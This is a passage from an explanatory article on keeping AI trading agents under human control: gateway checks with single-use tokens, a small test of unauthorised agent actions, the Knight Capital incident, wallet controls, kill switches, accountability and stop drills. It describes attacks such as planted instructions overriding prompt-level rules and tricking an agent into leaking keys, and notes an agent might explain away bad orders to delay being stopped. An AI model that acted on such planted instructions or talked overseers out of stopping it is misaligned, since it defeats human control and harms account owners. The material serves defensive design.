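5. **A gateway releases the order.** The software connected to the broker checks that the token is genuine, unexpired, unused and matches the order. It then marks the token as used.

If someone changes 500 shares to 5,000 after the check, the hash no longer matches and the gateway rejects the order. The gateway also rejects the order if the agent sends it again with the same token, because the token has already been used.

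Gong and colleagues tested 36 unauthorised actions, covering nine types of attack in each of four areas of finance. They compared their design with an agent that could act directly and with a "prompt policy" version, which applied rules in the same software layer that ran the agent.

| | Direct agent | Prompt policy | Separate authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive amount, forbidden asset, expired mandate or missing approval | Accepted 16 of 16 | Accepted 0 | Accepted 0 |
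| Outdated policy, planted instruction, changed recipient, changed payment route or reused permission | Accepted 20 of 20 | Accepted 20 | Accepted 0 |
| Valid actions | Accepted 8 of 8 | Accepted 8 | Accepted 8 |

The prompt-policy version failed on the attacks that overrode its rules, relied on an old policy or took place after the check. This supports putting the final check at the gateway, where the agent can't go around it.

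The test was small and used no live language model. The researchers wrote both the attacks and the defences, and each defence either included the relevant check or did not, so all-or-nothing scores were expected. The 36 cases are also closer to nine separate tests, because each attack was repeated in four settings. The result of zero out of 36 shows that the design works as intended on these attacks, but not how often it would fail at a real firm. Nobody tried to steal a signing key or break into the rule layer.

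An agent can also repeat an approved trade without reusing a one-time token. Suppose a person approves one purchase of 500 shares, the broker fills the order, and the confirmation gets lost. The agent concludes that the order failed and asks again. If the rule layer issues a new token under the same approval, the agent buys another 500 shares. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) calls this semantic replay and proposes counting what has been spent against the approval, however many tokens the software issues.

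Teams of agents need a similar rule for passing on permissions. In *AGENTCAP* (2026), an agent can hand another agent a permission for the same action, but the new permission can't last longer or allow more uses than the original. Each handover also reduces the number of further handovers allowed, so the chain has to end.

A stop command must also cancel any unused tokens. If tokens last 30 seconds and the gateway does not check for cancellations, the agent can keep trading for up to 30 seconds after a person stops it. Gong and colleagues did not test how quickly a cancellation takes effect. Their design refuses every trade when the rule layer fails, which is safe for new purchases but could block an urgent hedge. The firm therefore needs to set up a manual route to the market, with its own approvals and records, before the rule layer fails.

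### What happened at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital's staff could see that something was wrong but took 45 minutes to stop it. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what they saw and did.

A technician had missed one of the firm's eight order servers when copying new code to them, and no second person checked the work. Starting at 8:01 that morning, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with the old code, called Power Peg. The firm had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

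Senior staff soon saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to any system that could block orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limits or sound an alarm, and it fell behind as trading increased. The account also combined positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the large positions had come from.

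They then tried to repair the system while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old code on those servers as well. The firm had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. When the orders stopped, the firm held about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and had sold short about $3.15 billion in 74 others.

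The firm lost more than $460 million, or over $10 million a minute. Suppose an unnecessary disconnection would have cost it $1 million, and disconnecting five minutes earlier would have saved $50 million if the fault was real. Disconnecting would then have been worthwhile if staff thought there was more than a 2% chance of a real fault, even if they didn't know the cause.

Knight's software followed fixed rules. An LLM agent could make the delay longer, because it can explain strange orders plausibly while it keeps sending them. The person on duty should be allowed to stop an agent without first consulting the agent or a manager.

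Reviewing earlier mistakes could also have helped. In October 2011, a Knight trading desk accidentally used test data to produce live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that fault but did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

### Who can stop an agent on a public ledger

An agent trades on a public ledger without a broker, so its owner has to build these powers into the wallet. The contracts the agent trades with may also have their own controls.

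| Control | Who usually holds the power | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | The owner sets it and the wallet enforces it | Recover losses within the cap |
| Expiring key | The owner issues it and can cancel it early | Reverse transfers already made |
| Approved-contract list | The owner or a committee | Prevent a bad trade on an approved contract |
| Multi-signature approval | A group, such as any two of three people | Reverse a transfer the group approved by mistake |
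| Time delay | The wallet enforces it, and a chosen person can cancel during the wait | Allow a fast exit |
| Emergency pause | Whoever holds the pause key | Bring back money that has left |

The agent should never hold the wallet's main key. Another survey titled *SoK*, on the security of agents that make payments, notes that attackers can trick an LLM agent into revealing or misusing its keys, and recommends permissions that cover one narrow task. Suppose a wallet holds $3 million. A thief with the main key could take all of it. If the agent instead holds a key that expires after seven days and can spend $10,000 a day, a thief who steals that key can take only about $70,000, even if nobody notices.

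These controls are already in use. Ethereum's Pectra upgrade in May 2025 let ordinary accounts run smart-contract code, so an owner can add spending caps and temporary keys without moving to a new wallet. The original key still has full control, so the agent must use a different one.

Expiring permissions are common in small payments. In August 2026, Gong and colleagues sampled 1,700 recent transactions on Base, a public ledger, from addresses linked to x402, a system that lets software pay for online services. In 1,193 of them, the payer had signed a single-use permission that fixed the recipient, amount and period of validity. The median payment was 10 cents and the largest was $25. The records don't show whether an AI agent made any of the payments, and they provide little evidence of how the same controls would work for large trades.

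Two thefts in 2025 show the limits of group approval and emergency pauses, though neither involved a trading agent. In February, thieves took about $1.5 billion from the crypto exchange Bybit, whose wallet required several people to sign. According to Bybit, the signing screen showed the correct address while the transaction changed the wallet's code. The signers all relied on the same misleading display, so the extra signatures added little protection. Signers should check a transaction on separate devices that don't rely on the same software.

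In May, an attacker took about $220 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui ledger. Cetus paused its contracts, and the operators of the computers that run Sui refused transactions from the attacker's addresses. This froze about $160 million, but the attacker had already moved roughly $60 million to Ethereum, where the operators had no power over it. The freeze protected many depositors but also showed that a fairly small group could block an account on a ledger that is supposed to have no central operator.

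#### When a pause does harm

Pausing a contract to stop a thief can also trap honest users' money. Suppose an agent has 500 ETH and $1,500,000 in a pool when ETH trades at $3,000. Someone pauses the pool, and ETH then falls 20% on other markets. The agent's deposit loses $300,000 in value while its owner can neither withdraw the coins nor sell them. Similarly, if a lending contract blocks repayments during a pause, liquidators may seize borrowers' deposits as soon as the contract reopens.

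A narrower pause avoids some of this harm by stopping new deposits and loans while leaving repayments and withdrawals open. That works if an agent is trading badly, but not if a thief is draining the pool, because then the pause has to stop withdrawals.

Anyone who can pause a market has power over everyone in it. A dishonest key holder could sell ETH elsewhere, pause the pool, and buy the ETH back for less if news of the pause lowers the price. Someone who can replace the contract's code has even more power, because they may be able to remove the spending cap. Gong and colleagues warn that such a key may concentrate more authority than an ordinary delegation would. They add that several signatures prove only that the right keys approved a change, which may still be unwise.

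For the owner's own wallet, stopping the agent should be easier than restarting it. Suppose each of three signers independently has a 70% chance of responding within ten minutes. At least one will respond 97% of the time, but at least two only 78% of the time. One signature should therefore be enough to pause the agent, and two should be required to restart it. Lowering a cap should take effect immediately, while raising it could require two signatures and a 48-hour delay, so that somebody has time to object.

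### Cancel, hold, hedge or unwind

Stopping an agent does not remove the positions it has already built. The usual first step is to cancel its open orders. A kill switch can do this quickly, but it may also cancel an order that was protecting the account, so the person in charge should immediately check which positions and orders remain at the broker. Exchanges sometimes cancel clearly mistaken trades, but a firm shouldn't count on this, as Knight's loss shows.

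The person then has to choose what to do with the positions:

| Choice | When it makes sense | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | The position is small, or few buyers are available | The price moves further |
| Hedge | A liquid contract closely follows the position | The two prices move apart |
| Unwind | The position breaks the mandate or relies on borrowed money | Selling quickly lowers the price |

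Suppose a stopped agent owns £2 million of one company's shares, which have an annual volatility of 25%. One standard deviation of the holding's daily change in value is about £31,500. Selling everything at once might lower the average sale price by 1.5%, which would cost the firm £30,000. Selling over a day might cost only £6,000, but the firm would be exposed to price changes in the meantime.

The firm could reduce that exposure by selling index futures, but how well this works depends on how closely the shares follow the index. With a correlation of 0.6, the best hedge lowers the standard deviation only to about £25,200. For a broad portfolio with the same volatility and a correlation of 0.95, the best hedge lowers it to about £9,800. Hedging therefore often works better when an agent has bought shares in many companies than when it has bought too much of one.

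Knight's position would have been hard to hedge this way. Its purchases and short sales nearly cancelled out, leaving a net position of only about $350 million, but the firm still faced gains and losses on $6.65 billion of positions in 154 companies. An index future could not have offset the price movements of those individual stocks.

A person or a simple execution program, rather than the agent that caused the problem, should unwind the positions, using separate limits and a different key.

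### Who answers for the agent

An agent can't pay a fine or lose a job, so responsibility has to rest with a firm or a person. The rules in Britain, the European Union and the United States all place it on the regulated firm but differ on the role of individual managers.

The European rules are the most detailed on outside suppliers. ESMA's non-binding briefing says a firm is responsible for the algorithms it gets from suppliers and must be able to suspend them without the supplier's consent. A firm that gives clients direct electronic access to an exchange must also make sure that the clients' algorithms comply. If a client is not a regulated investment firm, the access provider alone is responsible.

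Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime also requires financial firms to make named senior managers responsible for parts of the business. Regulators can act against a manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. The manager of a trading desk would therefore need to show that the firm had tested the agent, set limits and made sure somebody could stop it. Breeden said existing frameworks were not designed for autonomous agents and finance may need more sophisticated accountability rules.

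In the United States, the rule that Knight broke requires a broker's chief executive to certify every year that its market-access controls comply. Knight's chief executive had signed a document that said only that the firm had "processes" to comply, which the SEC found inadequate. The SEC brought its case against the firm, which agreed to pay $12 million, according to an SEC press release (2013). The rule covers brokers with market access, so it doesn't directly cover everyone who owns an agent. The model-risk guidance for American banks excludes agentic AI.

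The AFM proposes closing part of this gap by requiring each agent that can place, change, route or cancel orders to have a "sponsor-of-record", a person or legal entity that answers for it. If one agent creates another, the new agent would have the same regulatory status as the original. This would make the responsible party easier to find, but a customer, a broker and a model supplier could still disagree about who should pay for a loss.

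*Financial Body Warns AI In Trading Needs Human Oversight* (Davidson, 2026) reported that a standards body for wholesale markets expected AI to replace people in trading, making human accountability critical. A firm should write down who approves the agent's mandate, who can stop the agent, who decides what happens to its positions and who can restart it. The person who restarts it should not be someone whose bonus shrinks while it is off.

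### A timed override drill

The time allowed for stopping an agent should depend on how fast it can lose money:

time allowed = largest acceptable loss ÷ worst loss per minute

If a faulty agent places 60 orders a minute and loses £10 on each, it loses £600 a minute. An owner who can accept a £3,000 loss has five minutes to notice the fault and stop the agent.

To test this, the firm runs the agent in a simulated account connected to the real alerts, screens and stop controls. Without warning the person on duty, a tester makes the agent repeat an order that has already been filled. The time limits below suit this agent, and a faster one would need shorter limits.

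| Time after the fault | What should happen | Evidence of a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | An alert names the agent and the broken limit | The alert reaches a person, not just a log |
| 1 minute | The person on duty stops the agent without asking permission | The gateway refuses its next order |
| 2 minutes | Software cancels open orders, unused tokens and temporary keys | The broker or ledger confirms that none still work |
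| 5 minutes | A second person obtains the actual positions | The figures come from the broker or ledger, not the agent |
| 10 minutes | The named manager decides whether to hold, hedge or unwind | The log shows the decision and the reason |
| 30 minutes | The team finds the cause in a saved copy of the system | Nobody has changed the live system |
| Before restarting | Two people approve the fix and lower the agent's limits | The agent passes the same test again |

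The firm should repeat the drill with the usual person on holiday, the monitoring screen ten minutes behind, or the rule layer offline. For an agent on a public ledger, the tester should also triple the fees, delay transactions and make one signer unreachable. The firm should also test whether the person on duty waits when the agent gives a convincing explanation for its orders.

Passing one drill is weak evidence that the team will handle a real fault. Even a team that passes ten in a row could have a true failure rate of about 25%, and a real fault may come at a worse moment than any of the drills did.
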